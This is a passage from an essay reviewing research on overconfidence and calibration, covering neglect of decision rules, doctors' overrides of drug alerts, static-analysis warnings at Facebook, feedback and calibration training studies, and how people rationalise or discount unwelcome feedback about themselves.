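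This is a correlation, and knowledge differs from confidence. Fans who know a lot about baseball may enjoy using their knowledge or have good reasons to doubt the rule in a particular year. Whitecotton's study of financial analysts, which Sieck and Arkes also cite, measured confidence itself. The analysts who were surest of their forecasting ability after two practice trials later relied least on a decision aid. This study is more relevant, but it also didn't try to change anyone's confidence.

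In the work by Arkes and colleagues, offering people money for accuracy made them use the rule less, apparently because they tried harder and so added their own judgment. In *Education Increases Decision-rule Use* (Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues, 2022), 171 participants, most of them students, predicted the first-year grades of applicants to a Dutch university. They saw each applicant's school grades, admission-test score and personal statement, together with the prediction of a rule based on the first two. Here, however, participants who could earn up to €5 for accurate predictions stayed slightly closer to the rule than the others did. The effect of incentives on neglect is therefore unsettled.

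Neumann and colleagues were mainly interested in ignorance, another possible explanation besides overconfidence. Many people have never heard that simple rules tend to predict better than experts, so they may sensibly prefer a careful reading of the file. Some participants watched a ten-minute video explaining why rules predict better and why adjusting a rule's predictions usually makes them less accurate. These participants then departed from the rule much less than the others did (a difference of 0.72 standard deviations), and their predictions were more accurate.

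A month later, the people who had seen the video were still following the rule about as closely as before. The others had moved closer to it, which narrowed the gap to 0.44, and there was no longer a clear difference in accuracy. Even the best group did worse than the rule alone. Everyone had learned each applicant's real grades straight after predicting them, but nobody seemed to trust the rule more as a session went on. People's reports of how much they used the rule correlated at only 0.40 to 0.48 with how closely they had followed it, which is a reason for caution about surveys like the one on the ankle rule.

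### When ignoring a warning is sensible

People have to choose to consult an aid like the juror equation. Much of the software people use at work instead interrupts them with warnings, and they soon learn that most of these are wrong or unimportant.

Suppose a combination of drugs is dangerous for 10 patients in every 1,000. A warning appears for 9 of those 10, but also for 99 of the 990 patients who are in no danger, so only 9 of the 108 warnings, or about 8%, are correct. If missing a real problem is 10 times as bad as having to check a warning, ignoring a warning is on average 0.83 times as bad as checking it, and is the better choice. If missing a real problem is 100 times as bad, ignoring a warning is on average 8.3 times as bad as checking it, and the doctor should check every time, even though 11 warnings in 12 are false.

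The share of warnings that people override does not show who is behaving sensibly. If two doctors each got those 108 warnings and heeded nine, both would have overridden 92% of them. But one could have picked out the nine real problems, while the other chose nine warnings at random, which would catch fewer than one real problem on average.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing systems warn doctors when they order two drugs that may interact badly. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that prescribers override most of these warnings. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of the 7,098 interaction alerts they received in 2020.

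Doctors who overrode an alert may still have followed its advice while going ahead with the prescription. Alanazi and colleagues found that doctors gave the reason "will monitor as recommended" in 33% of overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" in another 27%. If they did what they said, they set aside the advice in about 37% of all alerts. That estimate is generous to the doctors, because a reason that someone picks to get past a screen is weak evidence that they monitored the patient afterwards.

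Doctors also override alerts selectively. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of these alerts (37%), and 845 of those overrides concerned patients who had taken such painkillers before. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with that history and 4% of the alerts for patients without it. If a patient has already taken a drug without trouble, the doctor has some evidence that it is safe, although some harms of painkillers build up slowly. Doctors also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the more severe form of the genetic problem (30%, against 39% for the milder form). These differences would not appear if doctors were uniformly overconfident and dismissed every warning.

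Specialties differed widely too. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of the alerts, family and internal medicine doctors 52% and rheumatologists 57%. Rheumatologists prescribe these painkillers often, so their figure resembles the baseball result, in which people who knew more about the subject used the rule less. The published percentages don't show whether rheumatologists overrode more alerts because they were overconfident, because they knew the drugs better or because more of their patients were already taking them.

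Many writers blame ignored alerts on alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to alerts because there are too many of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, complain that the term is poorly defined and distinguish two processes behind it. Clinicians may have too much work and too many alerts to pick out the informative ones (cognitive overload), or they may stop reacting to an alert they have seen repeatedly (desensitisation). Cutting the total number of alerts should help with overload, and repeating the same alert less often should help with desensitisation.

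Doctors show no obvious sign of becoming desensitised to the painkiller alerts. They overrode 40% of them in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024. But these figures combine all the doctors, so new staff could hide growing desensitisation among those who had been seeing the alerts for years.

Habitual overriding is more worrying than selective overriding because it affects good alerts as well as bad ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a reflex, so that clinicians miss alerts that could have prevented harm. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, raise the same concern about important alerts at a Japanese university hospital. Lowering a doctor's confidence would do little good in these cases, because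 a doctor who overrides by reflex hasn't judged the alert to be wrong and may not have read it.

Bad timing also leads people to ignore alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that popped up as they opened a patient's chart. One explained that they open a chart "with a very specific goal", and that updating the patient's resuscitation status was not a priority at that moment. This person didn't dispute the alert and might well have acted on it later.

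To attribute an override to overconfidence, a researcher would need an independent judgement of whether the alert was right and a measure of how sure the doctor was. Some researchers have begun to make the first kind of judgement. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) assessed whether alerts were clinically appropriate and how physicians responded to them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on whether overrides were justified. Without a measure of the doctor's confidence, an overconfident override can look the same in hospital records as a justified one or one made by a tired doctor.

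### Code checkers at Facebook

Programmers also get automated corrections from static analysis tools, which check code for likely mistakes without running it. Facebook's engineers described one such tool, Infer, in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*. At first, Infer checked all the company's Android code every night and produced a list of problems. The Infer team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them, but the programmers fixed almost none.

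False alarms do not explain this well. The team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false, which would mean that more than four in five pointed to a real fault. In the drug warning example, the figure was one in 12.

The team then had Infer check each code change when a programmer submitted it and post its findings as comments in the review that colleagues carry out before the change goes live. Programmers now fixed more than 70% of the reported problems, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same as before.

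The programmers were not surprised. They explained that to deal with a report about other code, they have to stop what they are doing and work out again how that code works, whereas during a review they already have the relevant code in mind. The nightly list also often went to someone who had nothing to do with the fault, and the person responsible might have left the company. Other tasks competing for their attention probably made this worse. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), a later account of how the company handles faults, reports that engineers can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and may spend hours on a report that turns out to be noise while an important one goes unnoticed.

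The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the two versions of the tool reported different sets of faults. The nightly list covered code that was already in the app, while the review comments normally covered only faults that the new change had introduced. A programmer may reasonably leave an old fault alone if the app has run with it for months without complaints. Colleagues can also see review comments, which makes the comments more awkward to ignore. The measure of success is a little generous, because *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* counts a report as acted on if the programmer changes the code so that the report disappears, even if the fault wasn't real.

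Even so, the response rose from almost nothing to over 70%, so overconfidence was unlikely to be the main reason programmers hadn't responded to the reports before. They paid more attention to the tool once its reports moved into code review, though the move did nothing to make them humbler about their work. The participants whom Sieck and Arkes prompted to compare themselves with the equation also paid more attention to it without first losing confidence in themselves.

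## Feedback and calibration training

Kluger and DeNisi's review, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), pooled 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on a task and people who did not. Feedback produced a mean improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, which would move an average performer ahead of about 66% of the people who got none. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the people who got feedback did worse.

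Chance in small studies explains only some of the negative results. The comparisons averaged 39 observations each. If every one had compared two groups of about 20 people, and feedback had always helped by 0.41, roughly one in ten would still have come out negative. Kluger and DeNisi also found no sign that bad news worked worse than good news on average. One of their examples is a mechanical device that showed students immediately whether each multiple-choice answer was right. Pressey reported in 1950 that it improved learning in most cases but reduced it in some, including Russian vocabulary lessons.

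### Attention to the task and attention to the self

In Kluger and DeNisi's explanation, people compare feedback with a goal or standard and try to close any gap. They can attend to only a few gaps at a time, and feedback changes which ones. It may direct their attention to the details of the task, the task as a whole, or themselves. A student who reads "you mixed up these two rules" thinks about the rules, but one who reads "you came 40th out of 45" may think about what sort of student comes 40th, which leaves less attention for the work and brings up feelings that interfere with it.

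Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback helped less when it contained praise or destructive criticism, because both draw people's attention to themselves. It helped more when the task was simple or familiar, so the people who most need feedback probably benefit least from it. Kluger and DeNisi recommend giving feedback only with a clear goal, because a goal keeps attention on the task.

On this theory, showing someone a chart that reads "75% sure, 60% right" should work better than telling them they are overconfident. However, the evidence for the theory comes from comparing different studies, and those that included praise may have differed from the rest in other ways. The theory is also mainly about motivation, while the studies measured performance, which can improve without any change in how sure people feel.

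*Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, a later meta-analysis by Zhai, Yang and colleagues, is more closely related to confidence, though it does not test the attention theory. It pooled 46 articles on whether many kinds of training, from classroom lessons to mindfulness, improve people's judgment of their own thinking. The average effect was 0.59 standard deviations. The effect depended on whether the training included feedback, but not on how long the training lasted. It was larger for general over- or underconfidence (0.49) than for the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones (0.33). Experiments on particular kinds of feedback show a much larger difference between these two outcomes.

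### Feedback on confidence and lessons on the subject

The classic study of calibration training was published by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in 1980. As Stone and Opel (2000) describe it in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, participants answered 200 two-choice general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. After each session they got a graph of their calibration and several scores, and discussed them with a researcher for five to ten minutes. Their calibration clearly improved, and most of the improvement seemed to come from the first session. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that one intensive session is enough. The training did not help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Benson and Önkal found the same in 1992 with people who forecast football games.

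Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and discrimination need different training. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks, half easy and half hard, and asked how likely it was that each came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. One group then received calibration feedback, which consisted of a personal graph and a few minutes of advice, chiefly to avoid unwarranted extreme probabilities. A second group heard a 30-minute lecture on how to recognise the four periods, and a third did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. In the table, average confidence is the share of right answers plus the overconfidence that Stone and Opel measured.

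| Group | Slides | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | Hard | 56% | 58% | 75% | 69% |
| Calibration feedback | Easy | 73% | 75% | 77% | 72% |
| Art lecture | Hard | 57% | 71% | 75% | 90% |
| Art lecture | Easy | 74% | 81% | 78% | 92% |
| Neither | Hard | 58% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Neither | Easy | 75% | 79% | 80% | 82% |

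The feedback made students less overconfident, but they lowered their confidence by similar amounts on the hard slides (six points) and the easy ones (four points). Before the feedback, they had been overconfident by 19 points on the hard slides but only four on the easy ones. Afterwards, they were still 11 points overconfident on the hard slides and had become slightly underconfident on the easy ones. Following the advice to avoid extreme numbers would produce much the same pattern, even if students were no better at telling which slides to doubt. They also had their graphs and notes beside them during the test, so they did not need to remember anything.

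The lecture made students much better at the task, and they believed it had made them better still. On the easy slides, their overconfidence rose from four points to 11. On the hard ones it stayed at about 18. Their Brier score on the hard slides still improved, from 0.287 to 0.233, because they now got far more answers right. (The feedback group's went from 0.293 to 0.259.)

That improvement could lose people money. The person in the earlier example gains 1 when right and loses 4 when wrong, so they need to be 80% sure before acting. If they matched the lecture group's averages on the hard slides, they would be 75% confident before the lecture and would not act. After it, they would be 90% confident but only 71% accurate, so they would act and lose an average of 0.43 each time. A short course on investments or diseases could have the same effect if it doesn't teach people how often they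 will still be wrong.

### Knowing which answers to doubt

The art students got advice about their confidence, but most people get only outcome feedback. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022), 443 people looked at a grid of letters for half a second, judged whether it held more Xs or Os, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half of them saw "correct" or "wrong" after each of 330 trials.

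The feedback made people no better at telling the grids apart, and no better at being more confident when right than when wrong. It did change how they used the responses. They favoured one letter less, and people who were better at the task tended to be more confident. The correlation between ability and average confidence was 0.27 with feedback and practically zero without it. The 1-to-4 confidence scale had no fixed link to probabilities, so the researchers could not say whether either group was overconfident. In a second experiment, a further 75 people did 3,500 trials over seven days, and feedback again improved neither their ability to tell the grids apart nor their ability to judge when they were right.

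Haddara and Rahnev concluded that feedback helps only as far as people are willing and able to change their strategy. The change in strategy did not last. When participants in the first experiment later judged, without feedback, whether a grid held more red or blue circles, those who had received feedback earlier were no better calibrated than the rest. They did answer faster on both tasks, with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that feedback had not made them more cautious.

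Perhaps being told "right" or "wrong" is not enough, and people need to see their own predictions beside the results. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants studied lists of words and predicted how likely they were to remember each one. People expect to remember words in large print better, although print size makes little or no difference, and they underestimate how much studying a word a second time helps. After each list, some participants saw which words they had recalled next to their own predictions, sorted by print size and by how many times they had studied each word. In the last two experiments, the researchers also explained these illusions, including why large print feels easier to learn and why that feeling is misleading.

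Neither kind of feedback reliably corrected the illusions. The explanation partly corrected the error about repeated study in the third experiment, but not when the researchers tried again in the fourth. In three of the experiments, people came to rely less on print size over successive lists, whether or not they received feedback. Navarro-Báez and colleagues note that earlier studies had more success with overall predictions ("how many of these will I remember?") than with predictions about single items. People can accept a correction to their total and still trust their feeling that they will remember a particular word.

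*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that people can learn which answers to doubt. Over eight sessions and 2,160 trials, 61 people judged which of two images was brighter. The control group earned points for its performance on the task, while the other group earned points for matching confidence to accuracy, scored as one minus the Brier score. Only the second group became better calibrated, and its improvement also appeared in a memory test on which nobody had trained.

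Part of this was learning the scoring system. The rule counted "low confidence" as a 33% chance of being right and "high confidence" as 67%, while the researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 75% of the time. A person who rated every answer "low" would average 0.64 points, and one who rated every answer "high" would average 0.81, without any better idea of which answers were wrong. Confidence jumped in the first session and stayed up. But the trained group's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, relative to its skill at the task, also rose gradually over the eight sessions. In simulations by Carpenter and colleagues, a shift in confidence alone did not produce that rise.

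Some insight seems to be trainable, given thousands of trials and feedback specifically on confidence. The evidence that this particular gain carried over to the memory test was inconclusive, and Rouy and colleagues have published a critique of the study as a whole. The study also provides little evidence that training can reduce overconfidence, since the successful trainees ended up more confident than they began.

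### Intelligence analysts and forecasting tournaments

In most of these studies, the participants were overconfident and the training lowered their confidence, so it is impossible to tell whether they learned to judge their answers or merely to report lower confidence. Researchers can distinguish these explanations when the same people are overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. Kelly and Mandel (2024) found such a case by chance in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, having expected overconfidence on both tasks.

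One study tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. The course gave repeated quizzes with outcome and calibration feedback, and taught several techniques. In one, an analyst who claims to be 80% sure imagines choosing between $1,000 if the answer is right and a spin of a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. Preferring the wheel means 80% was too high. In another, the analyst assumes the answer is wrong and thinks of reasons why.

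The tests were about the populations of large cities. On one task, the analysts gave 90% ranges, which were far too narrow before the course and better after it. On the other, they judged statements true or false and rated their confidence. They were already underconfident on this task, and the course made them more so.

Across the two tasks together, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 points to one, but the final figure is so low because underconfidence on one task offset overconfidence on the other. When Kelly and Mandel ignored the direction of the errors, the average miss had fallen only from 33 points to 19. Analysts who improved more on one task also did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made everyone less confident without making them better judges of their own answers. They point out that the course would have looked highly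 effective if they had used only the range task.

There was no untrained group, so some of the change may have come from taking the test twice. The course content may also have contributed, since trainees hear a lot about overconfidence and are told they will probably show it. The result still matters for the analysts' work, because an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 forecasts, cited by Kelly and Mandel, found intelligence analysts underconfident. Training that lowers their confidence further would make their reports vaguer and less useful to the people who act on them.

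The evidence from forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to predict world events, is more encouraging. Kelly and Mandel cite work by Mellers and colleagues (2014) and Moore and colleagues (2017) as evidence that calibration feedback helps with geopolitical forecasts. Moore and colleagues found better calibration after training that included such feedback, and attributed the improvement to lower overconfidence. Because these forecasts concerned real events, they are better evidence than trivia quizzes. But a uniform cut in confidence would also improve the calibration of forecasters who start out overconfident. To rule that out, one would want to see the same forecasters raise their probabilities on the kinds of question where they had been underconfident. Chang and colleagues (2018) made a related criticism of intelligence agencies, whose methods for reducing bias often assume its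 direction.

A uniform cut in confidence is still useful if people are known to be overconfident and will stay that way. It becomes too large when the questions get easier or the people get better at answering them.

### Picking up caution from an AI

People can make such a shift without any lesson. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, the experiment with images of white blood cells, found that novices became better calibrated just by seeing a classifier's overly cautious probabilities. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, which means that the typical gap between a stated probability and the actual frequency shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20.

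The display that was well calibrated for the classifier did not help the novices. The classifier was right 94% of the time, so calibrated probabilities had to be extreme. On more than 80% of the images, they were at most 10% or at least 90%. The novices were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their own answers were already that extreme, so seeing extreme probabilities gave them no reason to change. The cautious version, whose confidence levels were learned from human judgments, was closer to what the novices' own skill justified. After seeing it, they gave extreme answers less than 40% of the time.

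The researchers also tested whether people had learned which cells were hard to classify. They removed any uniform shift from each person's probabilities and checked whether what remained was more informative than before. It was very slightly more informative, by about the same amount in all three groups, including the one that had seen only verdicts without probabilities. The novices had learned from the classifier how cautious to be in general, but not which cells called for more caution. An underconfident learner would presumably pick up the same caution and become worse calibrated, but the experiment had no such group.

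### From better estimates to better choices

In all of these studies, the judgment was the only decision people made. Gilbert and colleagues at University College London have run a series of experiments in which people also decide how many reminders to set. Someone who overrates their memory would be expected to set too few, and someone who underrates it too many.

In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026), people had to remember which side of a box to drag certain numbered circles to. On each trial they could rely on memory for 10 points per circle or use reminders for 2 to 9 points per circle. Reminders made them almost perfectly accurate. If someone gets 60% right from memory and 100% with reminders, reminders are worth using whenever they earn more than 6 points per circle. The researchers could therefore work out each person's best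 policy and compare it with what they chose.

Half of the 164 participants first did five practice trials in which they predicted their score, then learned the result and whether they had over- or underestimated themselves. The others practised without predictions or feedback. Afterwards, the feedback group's predictions of their own accuracy were off by 16 points on average, against 26 for the others. The feedback group also chose better when to switch to reminders. People without feedback switched at about 5.1 points, when on average they should have waited for 6.7. People with feedback switched at 6.3, when they should have waited for 7.1, so their error was about half as large. A second experiment with 416 people repeated the result and found that making predictions without feedback did not help.

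In this study, a few minutes of feedback changed both people's beliefs about themselves and their behaviour. However, most of them were underconfident, and the feedback reduced their needless caution. Feedback might also make overconfident people set more reminders, but this cannot be confirmed from the averages. It is also uncertain whether better self-knowledge caused the better choices, because in the first experiment's feedback group, people's confidence no longer predicted when they used reminders once the researchers had allowed for what their best policy was.

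In an earlier version of the experiment, *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, Engeler and Gilbert gave people nine practice trials with similar feedback. Ngai and Gilbert report that the participants' predictions became more accurate, but they still used reminders as much as the control group. Grinschgl and colleagues likewise changed people's confidence in their memory with made-up scores and saw no change in how much they relied on it. Two changes might explain Ngai and Gilbert's own success. They offered a £1 bonus to everyone who scored in the top half, and they measured choices more precisely. The bonus may have mattered because some people use reminders to avoid the effort of remembering, and an accurate view of their memory doesn't remove that motive.

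### Correcting the person or correcting the estimate

If people mostly learn to shift all their answers in one direction, software could make that shift for them. Blanc and Setzer tried this with cash-flow forecasts by more than a hundred experts at a multinational company. A statistical model estimated the experts' usual errors and adjusted their new forecasts to offset them. Overall accuracy improved, but the model also made some accurate forecasts worse.

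Software that adjusts every estimate by a person's average error can make their accurate estimates worse. Suppose someone overestimates the length of rivers by 100% and the population of countries by 50%, but gets the heights of mountains right. The average error is +50%, so the software multiplies every new estimate by two-thirds. The populations are now right, but the river lengths are 33% too high and the mountain heights 33% too low. The average size of the error has dropped from 50% to 22%, even though the mountain estimates have got worse. Someone who saw the same figures could correct the other estimates and leave the mountain heights unchanged.

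In *Three Articles on a Decision Support System Providing Individual Error Pattern Feedback*, Balla (2024), working with Setzer and others, tested whether people use feedback selectively. In the first experiment, 74 people estimated 15 quantities. Some then had 30 seconds to look at their average percentage error and a list of their answers beside the correct ones, while the rest saw a blank page. Everyone then answered 15 new questions. For the people who had received no feedback, the researchers applied an automatic software correction to the second set of answers. More people reduced their error with feedback than would have done so with the automatic correction, and later experiments with 97 and 61 people had results in the same direction. The correction worked much better when the software could distinguish questions about rivers from those about mountains, but it still did not match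 the feedback.

These results favour showing people their errors, but only weakly. They show how many people improved, but not by how much. The experiments were small, and in the first one only three of the five predictions passed even a lenient statistical test. The people given feedback had also seen 15 correct answers, which could have taught them about rivers as well as about their own errors. The automatic correction was also crude. An estimate can be too high by 900% but never too low by more than 100%, so one or two wild overestimates can dominate the average and make the software lower every estimate. Balla presents the correction as a simple first example that better models could replace.

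The list also showed people whether each of their 90% ranges had contained the right answer, and this had more mixed results. In the experiments on rivers, mountains and populations, people who saw this feedback widened their ranges more often than those who did not. Balla found no clear support for that effect with new questions about calories, buildings and distances between cities.

An automatic correction would be even simpler for confidence. A hospital or company that knew its staff were overconfident by 20 percentage points could subtract 20 points from every probability they entered, without staff having to accept or remember the correction. This would help only with decisions that use the corrected number, because a doctor who entered 95% would still feel 95% sure when treating the patient, even if the system recorded 75%.

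## How unwelcome feedback is explained away

A doctor who stays 95% sure after seeing a record that shows 75% accuracy may have good reason to doubt the record, or may be rationalising because it is unwelcome. People who rationalise and people with sound doubts often make the same complaints, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the complaints alone.

### Management students and emotional intelligence

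Sheldon, Dunning and Ames studied such complaints in *Emotionally Unskilled, Unaware, and Uninterested in Learning More* (2014). They gave management students a test of emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise and deal with emotions. On average, the students scored near the 41st percentile but placed themselves near the 77th.

After the students received their results, those who had scored at about the 10th percentile lowered their self-ratings by only 18 points. Someone who started at the average self-rating of 77 would still have rated themselves at 59, above most people. Low scorers also tended to call the test inaccurate or the skill unimportant.

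The researchers offered the students a book on improving their emotional intelligence. Among the top quarter of scorers, 64% agreed to buy it, compared with 20% of the bottom quarter. Low scorers were also more reluctant to pay for coaching. The students' responses to these offers are closer to actual behaviour than their ratings are, but those who refused may have done so for reasons other than wounded pride. People who enjoy thinking about emotions may score higher and buy more books on the subject, and a low scorer who believed the result might still doubt that a book would help.

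### How far a sensible student would move

A revision of 18 points looks stubborn when the gap between self-rating and score is 67. But no test is perfect, and students have other evidence about themselves. Suppose a student places herself at the 77th percentile, with a standard deviation of 15 points to express how unsure she is, and the test puts her at the 10th, with a typical error of 20 points. By Bayes' rule, the weight she should give the test is

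15² / (15² + 20²) = 225 / 625 = 0.36.

Her new estimate is 77 − 0.36 × 67, or about 53, a drop of 24 points. This calculation treats percentiles as an ordinary scale, which is only roughly right near the ends. The estimate depends heavily on the two uncertainties.

| Uncertainty about herself | Error of the test | Weight on the test | New estimate | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 0.36 | 53 | 24 |
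| 15 | 25 | 0.26 | 59 | 18 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.69 | 31 | 46 |

If she thinks the test is slightly less reliable, with an error of 25 points, she should drop by 18 points, as the real students did. That much doubt would be reasonable, because questions about emotions lack the definite answers that arithmetic questions have, and test-makers usually have to score them by what most people or a panel of experts answered. So the small revision does not by itself prove that anyone was rationalising.

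Even so, the students were overconfident. On average they had overrated themselves by 36 points, so an uncertainty of 15 points was too small for most of them. With an uncertainty of 30, the same student should have lowered her estimate by 46 points. She can respond sensibly to the score and still end up far too sure of herself, because she was too sure before she saw it.

### Changing the complaint

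The third study provides stronger evidence of rationalising. The researchers had students vouch beforehand for either the accuracy of the test or the relevance of the skill. Low scorers then attacked whichever one they had not vouched for.

Low scorers in both groups objected wherever they could do so without contradicting themselves. If they had been acting on sensible doubt, the two groups should have ended up with much the same opinions, because answering a question about the test gives a student no new information about whether managers need emotional intelligence.

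When students score low, denying that the skill matters is more suspicious than criticising the test. A surprising result is some evidence that the test is faulty, just as you would doubt a bathroom scale that showed a loss of 20 kilos overnight. But a student's low score is hardly evidence about what managers need. One possible defence is that someone who has done well at work and then learns that they lack a skill has some reason to conclude that people can succeed without it. However, the low scorers who had earlier said the skill was important could have reasoned the same way, and they criticised the test instead.

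Sheldon and colleagues studied only professional students, who may care more than most people about looking like good managers, and relied largely on what the students reported about their own opinions. They also argued that low scorers passed up chances to improve because they had dismissed the feedback, but the evidence for that link is a correlation. A student who didn't want to spend the money could have disparaged the skill afterwards to justify not paying. And since researchers can't assign real ability at random, low scorers may have differed from high scorers in other ways, such as how much they respected such tests beforehand.

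### Bad news by chance

Drobner and Goerg (2021), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, avoided that last problem by making the feedback partly random, so two people with the same score could get different news. They had 419 people from the Technical University of Munich's participant pool solve 15 puzzles like those in IQ tests and estimate their chance of being in the top half of their session. Each person then received two signals about whether they were in the top half. Each signal came from one of three messengers, two of whom always told the truth and one of whom always lied, so it had a two-in-three chance of being right.

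Afterwards, the participants rated how much doing well on the test mattered for success in their studies and at work. With test scores held constant, each bad signal lowered the odds of a higher rating by about a quarter. The researchers had given half the participants an article in favour of IQ tests and the other half an article against them. Two bad signals lowered the rating for studies nearly as much as reading the article against the tests instead of the one in favour. People who received more bad signals also reported having tried less hard, although they had all finished the test before receiving any signals.

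This rationalising was strongest among the 155 people whose final estimates were lower than Bayes' rule warranted. Drobner and Goerg suggest that people protect their pride either by not fully believing the bad news or by believing it and deciding that the test doesn't matter. But the analysis was exploratory, and judging by the published margins of error, the more pessimistic people clearly differed from the rest only in how much effort they reported. The pattern could also have a more innocent explanation, since only people who accept that they did badly have anything to reconcile with their hopes for a career.

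If the suggestion is right, studies that measure only self-ratings would count some people as successes even though they have little reason to become more careful. These people agree that they are bad at a task, so their self-ratings fall, but they have decided that the task is unimportant.

Dolan (2025), in *Psychology researchers uncover how personality relates to rejection of negative feedback*, describes a larger experiment by Heine, Schmukle and Dufner in which all the feedback was random. The 1,744 participants, all German adults, judged emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Half then read that they had done better than 80% of a comparison group, and half that they had done worse than 80%. Those who got the bad result rated the test as less valid, the researchers who made it as less competent and social sensitivity as less important. They also gave lower ratings to unrelated objects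 such as a mug, so a bad mood probably explains part of the effect.

People with high self-esteem were more dismissive of the feedback, especially if they thought highly of their own social sensitivity. This alone doesn't show defensiveness, because the feedback was unrelated to their performance. Many who doubted it were right, and those with good reason to think themselves perceptive had the most reason to doubt a bad result. The lower ratings of social sensitivity as a trait are harder to justify.

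### Whether people give bad news less weight

People could also protect their pride by giving bad news too little weight, without making an excuse. Economists test for this by comparing how much people change their beliefs after good and bad news of equal reliability. If a signal is right two times in three, a good one should double the odds that a person is in the top half and a bad one should halve them. Someone who starts at 50% should therefore go up to 67% or down to 33%. Researchers express the response as a weight, where 1 means that people change the log odds as much as Bayes' rule requires and 0 means that they ignore the signal.

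Two experiments found that people discount bad news about themselves. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people feedback about their intelligence and beauty. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news they gave too little weight to the strength of the evidence, updated their beliefs much less predictably and became averse to learning more. In a neutral task, they responded to good and bad news in the same way. Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, found that people adjusted their beliefs about their own ability too little overall, and less for bad news than for good. Both tendencies were much weaker in a version of the task unrelated to their own ability.

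Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, found the opposite asymmetry, even where pride could not be the cause. Students at New York University estimated their chance of being in the top 15% on a quiz of mathematics and English, and the chances of other events, such as particular dice rolls. An $80 prize was sometimes at stake. The students gave more weight to "no" signals than to "yes" signals, and the imbalance was the same whether or not they had something to gain. It was larger for news about their own quiz result than for news about a partner's. That comparison alone might suggest that ego was the cause, but the students responded to news about the dice in much the same way as to news about their own result.

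| Experiment | Weight on good news (or "yes") | Weight on bad news (or "no") |
|---|---|---|
| Coutts: own quiz rank, or $80 at stake | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Coutts: nothing at stake | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Drobner and Goerg: article in favour of IQ tests | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Drobner and Goerg: article against IQ tests | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Other results are just as divided. Coutts notes that Ertac found people gave bad news more weight than good in a task about their own performance, and that Barron found they gave no extra weight to good news about money. Cavalan, de Gardelle and Vergnaud (2023), in *No evidence of biased updating in beliefs about absolute performance*, repeated and extended an earlier experiment about people's own scores rather than their ranks, and found that most people updated much as Bayes' rule prescribes. That would favour tools that report "12 out of 20" over tools that report "40th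 out of 45", though none of these experiments compared the two directly. Psychologists have a similar dispute about risks such as burglary or Alzheimer's disease. Burton and colleagues reported the same asymmetry for neutral events, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* describes a failed attempt to replicate it.

Part of the trouble is that a quiz and a roll of the dice differ in more than how much they matter to the ego. People start with different beliefs about them and are less certain what those beliefs should be. In Coutts's experiment the events were also rare, so 63% of the signals were negative, and people gave negative signals more weight after a run of them. Drobner and Goerg kept the test the same and used the two articles to change only how much it seemed to matter. People gave good news nearly twice the weight of bad news when the test seemed to matter, and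 about equal weight when it didn't. This is the cleanest evidence that pride can distort how people use feedback.

The study is weaker evidence that pride makes people resist bad news in particular. Readers of the article in favour of IQ tests ended up with estimates 4.8 points higher on average. The difference was 8.1 points among people who had received two good signals and 3.7 points among those who had received two bad ones, though the smaller difference could be chance. Pride may strengthen people's response to good news more than it weakens their response to bad news.

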